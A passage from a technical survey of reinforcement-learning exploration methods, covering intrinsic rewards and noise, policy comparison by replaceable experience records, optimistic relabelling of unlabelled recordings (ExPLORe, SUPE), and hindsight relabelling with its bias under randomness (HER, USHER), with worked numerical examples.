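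Random movement was a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell. It would probably do much worse in a maze.

Time in the learnable half does not explain all of the results. The paper attributes the visit-count agent's poor score to the time it spent among random cells, yet that agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random agent did. The lookup-table critic reached a low error with only 32% of its time there. The network trained once on each observation, in the order the agent encountered them, so the order of visits may matter as well as their number. The paper does not test this.

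The critic learned the noise level on the random side to within 5% by step 400. When it underestimates the noise there, the mistake tends to correct itself, because the reward stays high, the agent returns, and the critic gets more data. Mistaking a learnable cell for a noisy one is harder to correct, because the reward falls to zero and the agent has little reason to go back. In this experiment, both kinds of mistake had a chance to be corrected because the agent chose a random move 30% of the time and the neural critic shared what it learned among cells in the same row or column. A large building with many closed doors would offer fewer chances to correct them.

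### Paying only once for the same uncertainty

Given enough data, ensemble disagreement already fades on noise, but an agent that plans inside a learned model of its world can still be rewarded several times for the same gap in its knowledge. In Plan2Explore, an earlier method, the agent imagines short sequences of steps and receives a reward at each step for the disagreement among several models. A plan that stays at one poorly understood junction receives the full reward at every step, although the first visit might resolve most of the uncertainty.

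Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, derived a reward called conditional information gain, which removes this overlap. For step t of an imagined sequence, it is

rₜ = log(Kₜₜ + σ²d − overlapₜ)

Kₜₜ is the disagreement among five models at that step. σ²d is the estimated noise, summed over the d numbers that describe a state. The overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the same sequence already account for. The method calculates it by comparing which models deviate from the average at each step, and in what direction.

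Suppose disagreement is 1 at each of two successive steps and the noise term is 0.1. If the models disagree in unrelated ways at the two steps, the overlap is 0 and the second step earns log 1.1, or about 0.10. If they disagree in exactly the same way, the overlap is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the second step earns log 0.19, or about −1.66.

The researchers trained agents on twelve tasks without any task reward and recorded how often they happened to solve the task, or how much of the environment they covered. Five of the tasks included noise that the agent triggered itself. In two of the three noisy grid worlds, the "drop" action, which was useless for the task, randomly recoloured the visible floor. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the walls changed colour whenever one component of the robot's action exceeded a threshold. An agent could therefore keep producing new images indefinitely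 without going anywhere.

In the noisy grid worlds, RND, ICM and three other methods almost never solved the tasks. Plan2Explore still solved them, and conditional information gain did so more often. The largest difference between these two was in a noise-free chain of seven rooms, where removing the overlap produced about ten times as many successes. But in a noise-free maze with locked and blocked doors, a method that rewards varied states solved the task about twice as often as conditional information gain.

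Noise can still reduce coverage under ensemble disagreement, so Joseph and colleagues' description of it as immune to the noise by construction is too strong. Plan2Explore lost coverage in the noisy robot maze, and ensemble disagreement lost a third of its coverage in Hou and colleagues' noisy MountainCar. The models have to see enough noise before they all predict its average. They also have to disagree wherever they still have something to learn, but here all five trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. The noise estimate is one number shared by all states, so very noisy and quiet states receive the same correction.

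### When one agent's record can replace another's

In these experiments the researchers chose both the noise and the measure of exploration, such as coverage or prediction error. Viteri and colleagues propose a more general comparison, in which one policy explores better than another if its record of experience can replace the other's, but not the other way round.

The example is the machine whose alarm rings once or never. Inspection mode reveals at startup whether the alarm will ring but permanently darkens the display, while play mode keeps the random display active. In either mode, the agent notices the alarm if it rings. A *world* is one possible truth about when the alarm rings: at the first opportunity, at the second, and so on, or never.

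To find out whether policy A can replace policy B, the comparison proceeds as follows:

1. Run A for as long as necessary and keep the history of its actions and observations.
2. Use a fixed procedure to turn A's history into an imitation of what B would have seen from startup. The procedure may use random numbers, but it does not know which world is the real one.
3. In each world, measure the distance between the distribution of these imitations and the distribution of B's real histories.
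4. Find the world where the distance is largest, and choose the procedure that makes this largest distance as small as possible.

In symbols, the remaining error is

δ(A, B) = inf over G of sup over Q of d(G(A in Q), B in Q)

where G is a procedure and Q a world. The distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. A is at least as good as B if, for every finite length of B's history, running A for longer brings this error to zero. The number also has a practical meaning. Someone who uses the imitation to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1 loses at most δ in expected payoff, compared with someone who has B's real history.

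An inspector's record can replace a player's. The procedure copies the alarm observations, follows the player's rule for pressing buttons, and uses random numbers to generate the display's digits and colours. It can generate them because the rule that produces them is known and is the same in every world.

A player's record cannot replace an inspector's, because a procedure with only the player's record would have to supply the startup answer itself. Suppose the player has heard nothing for a million steps. The history so far is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never ring, but the correct answers are opposite. If the procedure outputs "it will ring" with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of them. Waiting longer does not help, because the alarm could always ring later still. A policy that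 inspects with probability s has an error of exactly (1 − s)/2.

This verdict depends on requiring accuracy in every world. If only average accuracy matters and time is unlimited, an agent that plays eventually does as well as one that inspects, though the inspector knows the answer immediately. After a long silence, the alarm will almost certainly never ring, and the worlds in which that guess is wrong have a tiny total probability.

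### Why the display earns more

The surprise reward for an observation is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the agent gave it, so less probable observations get a larger reward. Viteri and colleagues assume that the agent gives the alarm an even chance of ever ringing. At startup, the inspector sees the answer and a random colour, while the player sees a meaningless random digit and colour. Each observation carries two bits of surprise on average, so the reward does not favour the one useful fact available from the machine.

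Afterwards, the active display gives a reward of one bit at every other step, because the agent can choose the digit but never the colour. With a discount factor of 0.99, these rewards total about 50 bits. The inspector's display gives no further reward, and the remaining uncertainty about when the alarm will ring adds at most one bit in total. Inspection also reduces later surprise at the alarm, because an agent that has learned the alarm will never ring can predict each silence perfectly.

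The count-based reward is 1/√n the nth time the agent sees one of the machine's four possible readings. One reading repeated n times earns roughly 2√n in total, so the same number of observations earns more when spread over several readings. Over 10,000 steps, an inspector can earn at most 202 because it sees almost nothing but zeros, while a player earns at least 278 by always pressing the display button whose readings never coincide with the alarm's.

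Empowerment, in the version the paper analyses, measures how much information an agent's planned actions carry about a later observation. While the display is active, the agent can set the digit, which is worth one bit whenever the planned actions end at the display, but once the display is dark, the agent's actions change nothing. The inspector therefore loses this reward permanently, even though controlling the digit would never have taught it anything.

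A reward for spreading visits evenly across states can fail in a similar way. In a separate example with three states, one action reveals an unknown fact because the fact determines which of two states the agent reaches. Another action leads to one of the same two states at random. The reward favours the random action, even though it reveals nothing about the fact.

Viteri and colleagues do not analyse the learned repairs on this machine. Subtracting the noise correctly would stop the display from attracting the agent, because its random colours would earn no reward, but it would not necessarily make the agent inspect. The agent meets the startup answer only once per run, and a network that has seen many runs may have learned that the answer is "yes" half the time. It could then subtract the uncertainty about the answer as noise too.

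A result about *compression progress* shows a related difficulty for rewards based on improvement. An agent earns this reward when its updated model can describe the stored data more briefly than the old one. In the example, the agent has two buttons. The first press of one reveals a permanent fact about the world, and the first press of the other gives an unrelated random bit. Whichever button the agent presses first, the same bit then repeats forever. The two buttons produce data with the same statistics, so a learner that doesn't know which button is informative has no basis for rewarding one more than the other. The paper proves that, for any such learner, one way of wiring the buttons gives it a highest-scoring policy that never discovers the fact. The result does not show that every highest-scoring policy fails, and it does not apply if the learner knows how the buttons relate to the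 possible worlds.

### Many small changes of belief

An obvious response is to reward the agent directly for changes in its beliefs about which world is real. The way the reward measures those changes then matters, as a second example shows. Sixteen possible worlds, each a string of four bits, are equally likely at the start. The agent can choose to see all four bits at once, or to see three of them one after another and never see the fourth.

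The paper compares four rewards. Information gain is, on average, the fall in uncertainty measured in bits. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes in the worlds' probabilities, the absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in their square roots. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
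|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two rewards are higher for the choice that reveals less. Under the absolute reward, if the agent learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen worlds together lose the same amount, so the total change is 15/8. If the agent learns a single bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and those of the other half double, for a total change of 1. Three such steps earn 3. The reward adds up the changes at each step instead of measuring the net change from the start, so a series of small steps can earn more than one large step that reveals more.

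Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this problem because their expected totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. The agent's uncertainty falls from four bits to zero in one case and to one bit in the other, however many steps that takes.

The paper proves that the absolute and Hellinger rewards favour the three-bit choice for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards, so only fairly heavy discounting could change this. The loss is permanent because no later action reveals the fourth bit, and it is a loss on average as well as in the worst case. Yet both rewards favour inspection on the alarm machine, so a reward can pass one test of exploration and fail another, even with exact calculation and no noise.

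### When information rewards recognise every improvement

Inspection is the best policy on the alarm machine under both information gain and the Brier reward for every discount factor below 1. Without discounting, every policy earns the same over an infinite run, two bits of information and a Brier total of 2/3, because the player's average uncertainty also disappears eventually.

Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie cannot occur under the following conditions:

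- The number of possible worlds is finite, as are the numbers of actions and observations.
- The agent gives every world some positive probability at the start.
- The score is the undiscounted total.

Under these conditions, any strict improvement in exploration raises the score for both rewards. If some available policy can replace all the others, the policies that can do so are exactly the ones that score highest. The same holds for a broader family of rewards that measure how concentrated the agent's beliefs become. The number of worlds must be finite so that a small enough average error guarantees a small error in every world. If the least likely world has probability 0.01, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 even in that world. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no least likely one, and the average error can be small even if the agent fails in some world.

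The guarantee also holds for some infinite collections of worlds, roughly those that contain the limit of every convergent sequence of their worlds. For information gain, the agent's initial uncertainty must also be finite. The alarm machine fails the first requirement. In a sequence of worlds where the alarm rings later and later, inspection always gives the result "it will ring". In the limit, inspection still gives that result but the alarm never rings, and this is not one of the possible worlds.

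Discounting can also undo the guarantee. An agent may earn more reward for gaining one bit of information now than for gaining both that bit and another after a thousand steps, although the second option gives it strictly more evidence.

For collections of worlds without these properties, the paper builds a score directly from the replacement errors. It lists enough possible experiments to detect any improvement, measures how well a policy's record can reproduce each one, and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors from 1. This score rises with every strict improvement, but no algorithm can calculate it to arbitrary precision in all cases. The score also cannot remove a real constraint. For example, if a machine lets the agent read only one of two unknown bits, no policy can replace all the others.

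These theorems concern the best possible policies under each reward and do not predict which policies training will find. An agent that learns imperfectly might inspect the alarm even though its reward favours play, and one with a sound reward might never discover a good policy. An agent may also collect evidence during training that its final policy would not collect.

The paper's numerical study also uses exact planning instead of training, in 22 small collections of four or eight worlds. In 18 of them, policies chosen to minimise the average replacement error over three steps had a lower worst-case error on four-step histories than policies chosen by the Brier reward. They tied in two collections and did worse in two. The researchers designed the presentation and controls after seeing these cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier reward.

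## Recorded maze journeys relabelled with optimistic rewards

Most of the agents described so far earned bonuses for steps they had taken themselves. A robot may also have recordings of earlier journeys through the same building, perhaps by another robot with a different task. These recordings show where the corridors lead but contain no rewards for the new task. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExPLORe, which fills in each missing reward with a prediction plus a bonus for uncertainty. The agent then trains on the old journeys as if they had earned those rewards. ExPLORe keeps the goal and changes only the rewards, while other methods relabel recordings with goals the agent reached by accident or use uncertainty to choose goals.

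### Filling in the missing rewards

A recorded step consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. A step that the agent takes itself also has a reward r, which comes from the simulator. ExPLORe works as follows:

1. The agent starts with the recordings, an empty memory for new experience, an untrained policy and untrained networks for computing labels.
2. The agent takes one step in the maze and stores it with the simulator's reward.
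3. A reward model r̂ trains on the stored steps to predict the reward for an action in a given state. The random network distillation (RND) predictor h trains once on the newest step, with g as its fixed target.
4. The current networks compute a new label for every recorded step.
5. The agent updates its policy and value estimates, using new steps with their true rewards and recorded steps with their labels. It then returns to step 2.

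The label is

label(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + (1/L) ‖h(s, a) − g(s, a)‖²

where L is the number of outputs of each RND network, here 256. Both r̂ and h train only on new experience. A corridor that appears in a thousand recordings therefore still counts as unfamiliar until this agent has been there.

Researchers call this kind of estimate, a prediction plus an allowance for uncertainty, an *upper confidence bound*. The RND error only approximates this allowance, since it may be smaller than the possible error in the predicted reward.

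The agent learns with RLPD, an existing algorithm that trains on recordings and new experience together but needs rewards for both. Each training batch contains 128 new steps and 128 recorded ones. The recordings also lack any sign of where an episode would have ended under the new task, so another network predicts the probability of an ending, T̂. The value estimate for a recorded step then moves towards

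label(s, a) + γ(1 − T̂(s, a)) Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return for taking action a in state s, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose next.

### Beyond the edge of the agent's own experience

An agent might have reached square 10 of a 30-square corridor, while a recorded journey runs to square 30. An ordinary RND bonus applies only to steps in the agent's own memory, so the highest bonus the agent can learn about is probably near square 10, where it has been least often. The bonus draws the agent back there, and it may then reach square 11 by chance, which becomes the new edge of the area it has explored.

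With ExPLORe, the twenty steps from square 10 to square 30 are already in the training data. Suppose that each has a label of 0.1 and the familiar squares have labels of zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, going to the end of the corridor appears to be worth

0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 1.8

at square 10. Training passes this value back along the corridor, one step at a time, to squares the agent knows. The recordings also contain actions that lead onwards, so the agent can learn a route to square 30 before it has ever seen square 11. Li and colleagues describe the difference as exploring beyond the frontier of the agent's experience instead of along it.

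When the agent arrives, it collects the evidence needed to correct the optimistic label. Suppose the reward model had predicted 0.2 for a step in the last square and the RND error was 0.5, giving a label of 0.7. The simulator now returns the true reward. The reward model trains on it, and the RND predictor trains on the same step, which shrinks the bonus. If the square is empty, the label falls towards 0. If it contains the goal, the label approaches the goal's reward, and the recorded journey becomes a useful example of how to get there.

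This correction depends on how well the networks learn. In a task where a simulated hand had to move a ball, the reward model overfitted to the agent's recent experience, so Li and colleagues had to reset it every 1,000 steps. They also warn that labels can change quickly early in training, which may make learning unstable, and the method has no safeguard against this.

### Six maze tasks

The main navigation test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The reward is −1 at every step until the robot arrives and 0 at the goal, where the episode ends. Li and colleagues used three mazes of increasing size, with two sets of recordings for each. In the recordings, the robot walked between many other starting points and destinations, covering most of each maze. The researchers removed all rewards from the recordings,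 so the agent had to find the goal itself.

Each method had 300,000 steps and ten runs per task. The simulator determined success:

| Method | Reward for recorded steps | Bonus for new steps | Success in the mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recordings | None | None | Poor |
| No recordings, with RND | None | RND error | Poor |
| Labels without optimism | Predicted reward | None | Poor |
| ExPLORe | Predicted reward + RND error | None | Close to the result with true rewards |
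| True rewards on recordings | True reward | None | Reference |

The agent that used labels without optimism was ExPLORe without the RND term. Before the agent finds the goal, every reward it has received is −1, so a reward model trained on those rewards will tend to predict −1 for the whole maze. The recordings then give the agent no reason to prefer one corridor to another. When the researchers replaced RLPD with a different learning algorithm, no run without the RND term succeeded in the medium maze.

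To check that the improvement came from exploration, Li and colleagues divided each maze into squares and counted how many the robot had visited. ExPLORe covered far more squares than an agent trained on labels without optimism, especially in the larger mazes. The agent that used RND only on new steps also explored well, but much more slowly.

In the earlier *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the opposite choice. They gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero and found that this often worked well. Their agents learned entirely from recordings and could not visit a place to check an optimistic guess, so it was safer to label a reward too low than too high. Li and colleagues adapted this idea for comparison by giving recorded steps the lowest possible reward, but only ExPLORe largely recovered the performance achieved with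 true rewards.

Optimism mattered less in other tasks. For the simulated hand, where the recordings included expert demonstrations, training worked about as well without the bonus. In tasks where a robot arm worked from camera images, ExPLORe did better than training without the bonus but fell further short of training with true rewards. With 100 times as many recordings, an agent that began its attempts by imitating them did as well as training with true rewards, and ExPLORe had no real advantage over that agent.

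### Damaged recordings

Li and colleagues then damaged the recordings for one of the large mazes in three ways. First, they kept only a random 1% of the steps. ExPLORe still largely matched an agent that had true rewards for the same data.

In the next test, all steps near the goal were removed from the recordings, and ExPLORe never succeeded. Its bonus applied only to recorded steps, so once the agent had visited the places in the recordings, it had no incentive to go further. When new steps also earned an RND bonus, the agent learned the task. The bonus on recorded steps quickly brings the agent to the edge of the area the recordings cover, and the bonus on new steps encourages it to explore beyond that.

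In the third test, the researchers removed every recorded step that moved up or right, toward the goal, so the remaining steps could not be combined into a route from start to goal. The agent with true rewards on its recordings failed, but ExPLORe succeeded, which surprised the researchers. Unlike the true rewards of −1, the high labels probably still made distant parts of the maze attractive to the agent, which found the missing movements by trying its own actions.

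### Longer skills and a bonus on both kinds of data

The most direct successor is SUPE, which Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*. Before the task begins, SUPE cuts the recordings into segments of four steps and trains a network to compress each segment into eight numbers, which represent a skill. A low-level policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions from those numbers and then stays fixed. During the task, a high-level policy chooses a new skill every four steps. It learns partly from the same recorded segments, which SUPE labels with optimistic rewards much as ExPLORe labels single steps.

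Wilcoxson and colleagues also added the RND bonus to new experience. In tasks with rewards of −1 and 0, they simplified the label by replacing the reward model's prediction with a constant −1, and saw no loss of performance. A visit still shrinks the bonus, but finding the goal no longer raises the labels of recorded steps that reach it, so the agent has to learn the goal's reward from its own experience.

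In the ant mazes, the researchers measured how long each agent took to reach the goal for the first time. These averages, in thousands of steps, cover four goals per maze and eight runs per goal. A run that never reached the goal counts as 300:

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Very large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recordings | 150 | 200 | 230 |
| Skills from recordings, which the agent then discards | 50 | 100 | 90 |
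| ExPLORe with a bonus on new steps too | 40 | 41 | 56 |
| SUPE | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Learning skills and relabelling recordings each helped, and the combination helped most. The bonus was still necessary. When the researchers removed it from SUPE, performance dropped sharply across seven tasks. In the two largest maze sizes for a simulated humanoid, only SUPE achieved any success.

In ExPLORe, the extra bonus on new steps helped most with a goal in the medium maze that had few recordings nearby. It made performance slightly worse for some goals that the recordings covered well, probably because it led the agent to explore places it did not need to.

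SUPE also depends more on the quality of the recordings than ExPLORe does. When the recordings came from a robot that moved in random directions with very noisy actions, SUPE and the other skill-based methods failed completely, because a segment of random movement is a poor skill even when it is labelled with a high reward. ExPLORe's performance declined more gradually as the recordings got worse.

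A version of SUPE that learned its skills in a different way again shows why coverage is an imperfect measure. It covered more of the large maze than standard SUPE but took 180,000 steps on average to find the goal, compared with 27,000. Wilcoxson and colleagues say it covered more at least partly because it was still searching.

### Replacing the bonus for unfamiliar places

Two later methods also use recordings to guide exploration, but neither relies mainly on RND labels. *Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) removes both the reward and the repeated training. In its example, a robot asked for a cup should try the cups it has not yet picked up, rather than wave its arm at random or pick up a plate.

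They trained a policy on expert demonstrations to predict the expert's next action from the current state, a history of earlier states and a number describing how much the expert's future path would add to the coverage of that history. With a finite set of states, coverage is

1 / Σₛ [1 / (N(s) + λ)]

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and λ is a small constant. Take two states and, for easy arithmetic, λ = 1. Visiting the same state twice gives a coverage of 0.75, while visiting each once gives 1. At deployment, the robot supplies its own history and asks for high coverage. The policy then tends to choose expert behaviour that it has not tried yet, and it needs no further training to adapt.

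Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use recordings to estimate empowerment, which is how much control the agent has over its future from each state. In the ant maze, the estimate was highest at corridor junctions and low in dead ends. In a maze with random teleporters, it fell sharply at the teleporter entrances, where the agent could not control what happened next.

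The researchers warn that simply adding empowerment to the reward could keep the agent standing at a junction. They instead train a network to predict the highest empowerment the agent reaches in an episode, and add that prediction to the quantity the policy maximises. A junction counts once, however long the agent stays there, and leaving does not lower the bonus. The weight of the bonus falls steadily to zero by halfway through training.

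Adding the bonus to the basic learner improved results in five of nine combinations of task and recordings and made little difference in the rest. Adding it to RND or SUPE also helped in several tasks. The empowerment estimate is frozen once the task begins, so new visits cannot correct it as they can an ExPLORe label. Reducing the bonus to zero limits how long a mistaken estimate can influence the agent.

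### A door that is now closed

An agent can correct an ExPLORe label only if it can reach the place the label describes. Li and colleagues assume that the recordings come from the same environment as the new task, which *Composite Flow Matching for Reinforcement Learning with Shifted-Dynamics Data* (2025) describes as typical of methods that combine recordings with new experience. The following example is an inference from the algorithm, not an experimental result.

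Suppose someone closed a door after the recordings were made. The recordings still contain journeys through the doorway and around a loop of corridor behind it. Because the agent can no longer reach the loop, the reward model never receives a true reward from it and the RND predictor never trains on it, so the labels there stay high.

Let the discount factor be 0.95. The goal is ten steps away and pays 1 on the next step. The recorded loop is four steps away, and each step around it has a label of b:

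value of the goal = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

apparent value of the loop = 0.95⁴ × b / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 16.3b

The loop appears better once b exceeds 0.60 / 16.3, or about 0.037. This can happen even if the agent already knows the way to the goal. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, the threshold falls to about 0.009.

The agent would keep pushing at the closed door because of the bonus in its training data, even though it receives no reward there. ExPLORe adds the bonus only to recorded steps and leaves the agent's own steps with their true reward of zero. An agent watching a television, by contrast, does receive the bonus it seeks.

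The failed attempts do provide some correction. The training data now contain two outcomes for the same action: in the recordings the robot passes through the doorway, and in the new experience it stays where it is. The value estimate averages over both, as if the door opened some of the time. If a fraction p of the examples pass through, pushing until the door opens appears to be worth

0.95³ × p × 0.95 × 20b / (1 − 0.95(1 − p))

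from the starting point, where 20b is the value of the loop to an agent already inside it:

| Share of examples that pass through | Apparent value of the loop | Bonus at which it beats the goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3b | 0.037 |
| 1 in 2 | 15.5b | 0.039 |
| 1 in 10 | 11.2b | 0.053 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7b | 0.22 |

The apparent value barely changes at first, because an agent that keeps trying a door that opens half the time soon gets through. It falls substantially only when failures greatly outnumber successes. Half of every batch comes from the recordings, so the successes never disappear from training. If 0.1% of recorded steps pass through the doorway, about 10% of the agent's new steps would have to be failed attempts to bring p, the door's apparent chance of opening, down to 1 in 100.

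The AntMaze rewards would make the trap less likely, because the agent receives −1 for each step before the goal and circling forever accumulates a large penalty. If the reward model predicts −1 behind the door as well, the bonus has to exceed about 0.74 for the loop to have a higher predicted return than going to the goal. The RND error behind the door may also shrink somewhat as the predictor learns about similar corridors elsewhere, but the agent wouldn't learn from either effect that the door is closed.

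Random pictures in the recordings could cause a similar problem. If an old journey passes a television, the agent may never see the same pictures again, so their reward labels could stay high even though the agent can visit the room with the television.

Existing methods have serious difficulty when walls move. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well agents could apply what they learned in one ant maze to another with a different layout but the same start and goal. The agents could take a million steps in the original maze and 100,000 in the altered one, but no algorithm achieved meaningful returns. The tests did not include ExPLORe or combine old recordings with live practice in the altered maze, so they support the concern but do not confirm the example.

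Some of the methods in that benchmark discard old steps that no longer match the new environment, or lower their reward. For the closed door, removing the recorded steps through the doorway would be enough in principle, since the value of the loop can reach the agent only through them, but the agent would have to try the door a few times to learn which steps to remove. Reducing the bonus to zero on a schedule, as Garg and colleagues do, would also eventually end the attraction, but an agent that had not yet found the goal would lose its incentive to explore.

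Wagenmaker and colleagues' policy stores no value for the loop, but it might still return to the door. Its history contains the states it has visited, and a failed attempt adds only more states in front of the door, so the corridor behind the door would still look like the best way to increase coverage.

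## Hindsight relabelling and learned tests of arrival

Hindsight experience replay (HER) changes the goal, whereas optimistic relabelling keeps it and fills in the missing rewards. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the bathroom, HER stores the journey twice, as a failed trip to the kitchen and as a successful trip to the bathroom. The second copy is accurate, but it doesn't record whether the robot got there by a reliable route or by luck.

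### Storing a failure as a success

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They compare it to learning from a hockey shot that misses the net on the right, since the same shot would have scored if the net had been further right.

The policy and the value estimate both take the goal as an input. After each episode, the method does the following:

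1. It stores every step with the original goal and the reward for that goal.
2. For each step, it picks k extra goals from the states that the agent reached later in the same episode. A k of 4 or 8 worked best.
3. It stores the step again with each extra goal and recalculates the reward, which is 0 if the step achieved that goal and −1 otherwise.
4. The agent trains on a random mixture of the original and relabelled steps.

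In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move an object to a target position. The simulator's record of the object's position determined the reward for both original and relabelled goals, so the relabelled successes were still verified.

The extra copies help greatly in a toy problem where the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random pattern. A standard learner solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with HER it solved it at 50. A novelty bonus would not have let the standard learner reach 50 bits, because there are about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, far too many to visit.

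The arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. The basic learner failed at all three tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states helped somewhat, but only with sliding. HER solved all three almost perfectly. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to the target, but no version of this reward worked, with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, presumably because a clumsy push usually reduced its reward.

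### Why the method is sound without randomness

After a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the agent moves its estimate for goal g towards

r(s′, g) + γ × (highest value of any action in s′ for goal g)

This works if the recorded next states are a fair sample of what action a does in state s. In a deterministic world they are, because the action has only one possible result. Relabelling there changes how often the agent trains on each goal, but not what it learns about the action. In a stochastic world, the sample could be biased because HER chooses the goal after the outcome is known.

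Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved this in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*. Their theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action with nonzero probability. Each HER update is then, on average, a correct Q-learning update, and if the number of states is finite, the true optimal values are the only estimates that the updates leave unchanged. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find those values.

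### Luck that looks like skill

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. A corridor takes it to the goal on the eighth step, every time. A loose plank takes it there in one step, but only one time in ten. Otherwise the robot falls into a ditch and stays there. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are

corridor = 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

plank = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The robot tries the plank ten times, falls nine times and crosses once. HER stores the nine falls as successful trips to the ditch and the crossing as a successful trip to the goal. If the robot learned only from relabelled steps, every plank step labelled with the goal would be a success, and the robot would estimate the plank's value as 1.

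Keeping the original goals reduces the error but does not remove it. With eight relabelled copies for each original, the ten attempts produce one original success, nine original failures and eight relabelled successes that carry the goal's label. The plank now appears to succeed

(1 + 8) / (1 + 8 + 9) = 50% of the time

which is still slightly better than the corridor. More attempts don't help, because the proportions stay the same.

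Blier and Ollivier built an extreme version, in which one extra action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. They proved that HER overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to choose it every time. They also designed learning methods without this bias, which handled the freeze action but failed to learn a pushing task that HER solves.

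An earlier paper, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), instead traced the bias to the recorded actions, which a robot heading for the relabelled goal might not have chosen. It made the rewards for relabelled steps larger than those for real steps, which sped up learning on two simulated arm tasks. On the plank, this would backfire because it would raise the value of the successes that are already over-represented.

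### Weighting the lucky outcomes

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the problem as survivorship bias and correct it by giving lucky outcomes less weight. Leaving out some details, the weight of a relabelled step would be

P(g | s, a) / P(g | s′)

The numerator is the chance that HER will pick goal g, given only the state and the action. The denominator is the same chance given the next state as well. For a successful crossing, the weight is 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, which is the plank's true success rate.

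The falls still have to enter the calculation, and HER never labels a fall with the goal. USHER therefore draws a fraction α of its extra goals at random from all possible goals, whatever the outcome was, and uses the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s′)]

Let α be 0.5. Half of the plank steps labelled with the goal then come from the fair sample, where 10% are successes, and half come from HER's sample, where all are successes, so 55% are successes overall. A crossing gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18, and a fall gets 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The weighted share of successes is 0.55 × 0.18 ≈ 0.1, which matches the fair sample.

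The robot isn't given these probabilities, so a network has to learn them. The simulator still determines each reward, but the correction depends on the agent's own model. Extreme weights also make training unstable, and Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by keeping them between about 0.77 and 1.3. Limits that tight would only partly correct for an action as risky as the plank.

They compared HER and USHER on these tasks:

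| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a short route that often disables the robot | Took the short route | Took the long, safe route |
| Random jump followed by freezing | Always jumped | Learned to reach the goal |
| Car with noisy controls | Overestimated its prospects more as noise rose | Much less affected |
| Car at a traffic light | Ran the red light | Waited |
| Robot arm without randomness | Learned the tasks | Matched HER |
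| Throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
| Physical wheeled robot with a blocked short route | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When an obstacle blocked the short route, the HER robot drove into it repeatedly, while the USHER robot hit it once and went around. In simulation, HER succeeded about half the time and USHER nearly always. The physical result is weak evidence because the methods differed by two trials and the robot only replayed action sequences from the simulator. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

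### Copying relabelled successes

A simpler form of hindsight relabelling uses no value estimate. The agent labels each recorded action with a later outcome, then trains a policy to imitate the action when that outcome is the goal. *GCHR* (2025) still uses this kind of imitation as one part of a larger method.

Imitation is also vulnerable to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives the example of a choice among three actions, two of which are gambles and one of which always pays 1. A policy that imitates whatever preceded a high payoff will copy gambles that happened to win, even with unlimited data.

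Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found a second problem in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, and it doesn't depend on luck alone. They showed that each round of relabelled imitation amounts to two steps. The first averages the policies for all goals into one. The second reweights that average by how well each action serves the goal in question:

new policy(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) × average policy(a | s)

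The second step is a real improvement, but the first can lose more than the second gains. In a simplified version of their three-action example, task 1 always uses action 1, and task 2 always uses action 2, the only one that works for it. Task 3 succeeds 40% of the time with action 3, 30% with action 1 and never with action 2. The policy for task 3 starts out always choosing action 3, which is the best choice.

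Averaging gives each action a probability of 1/3. Reweighting for task 3 then gives action 1 a probability of 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, and action 3 the remaining 57%. The success rate falls from 40% to about 36%. In the next round the average gives action 1 even more weight, and after many rounds the policy chooses it almost every time and succeeds 30% of the time. This decline does not depend on limited data or a weak network.

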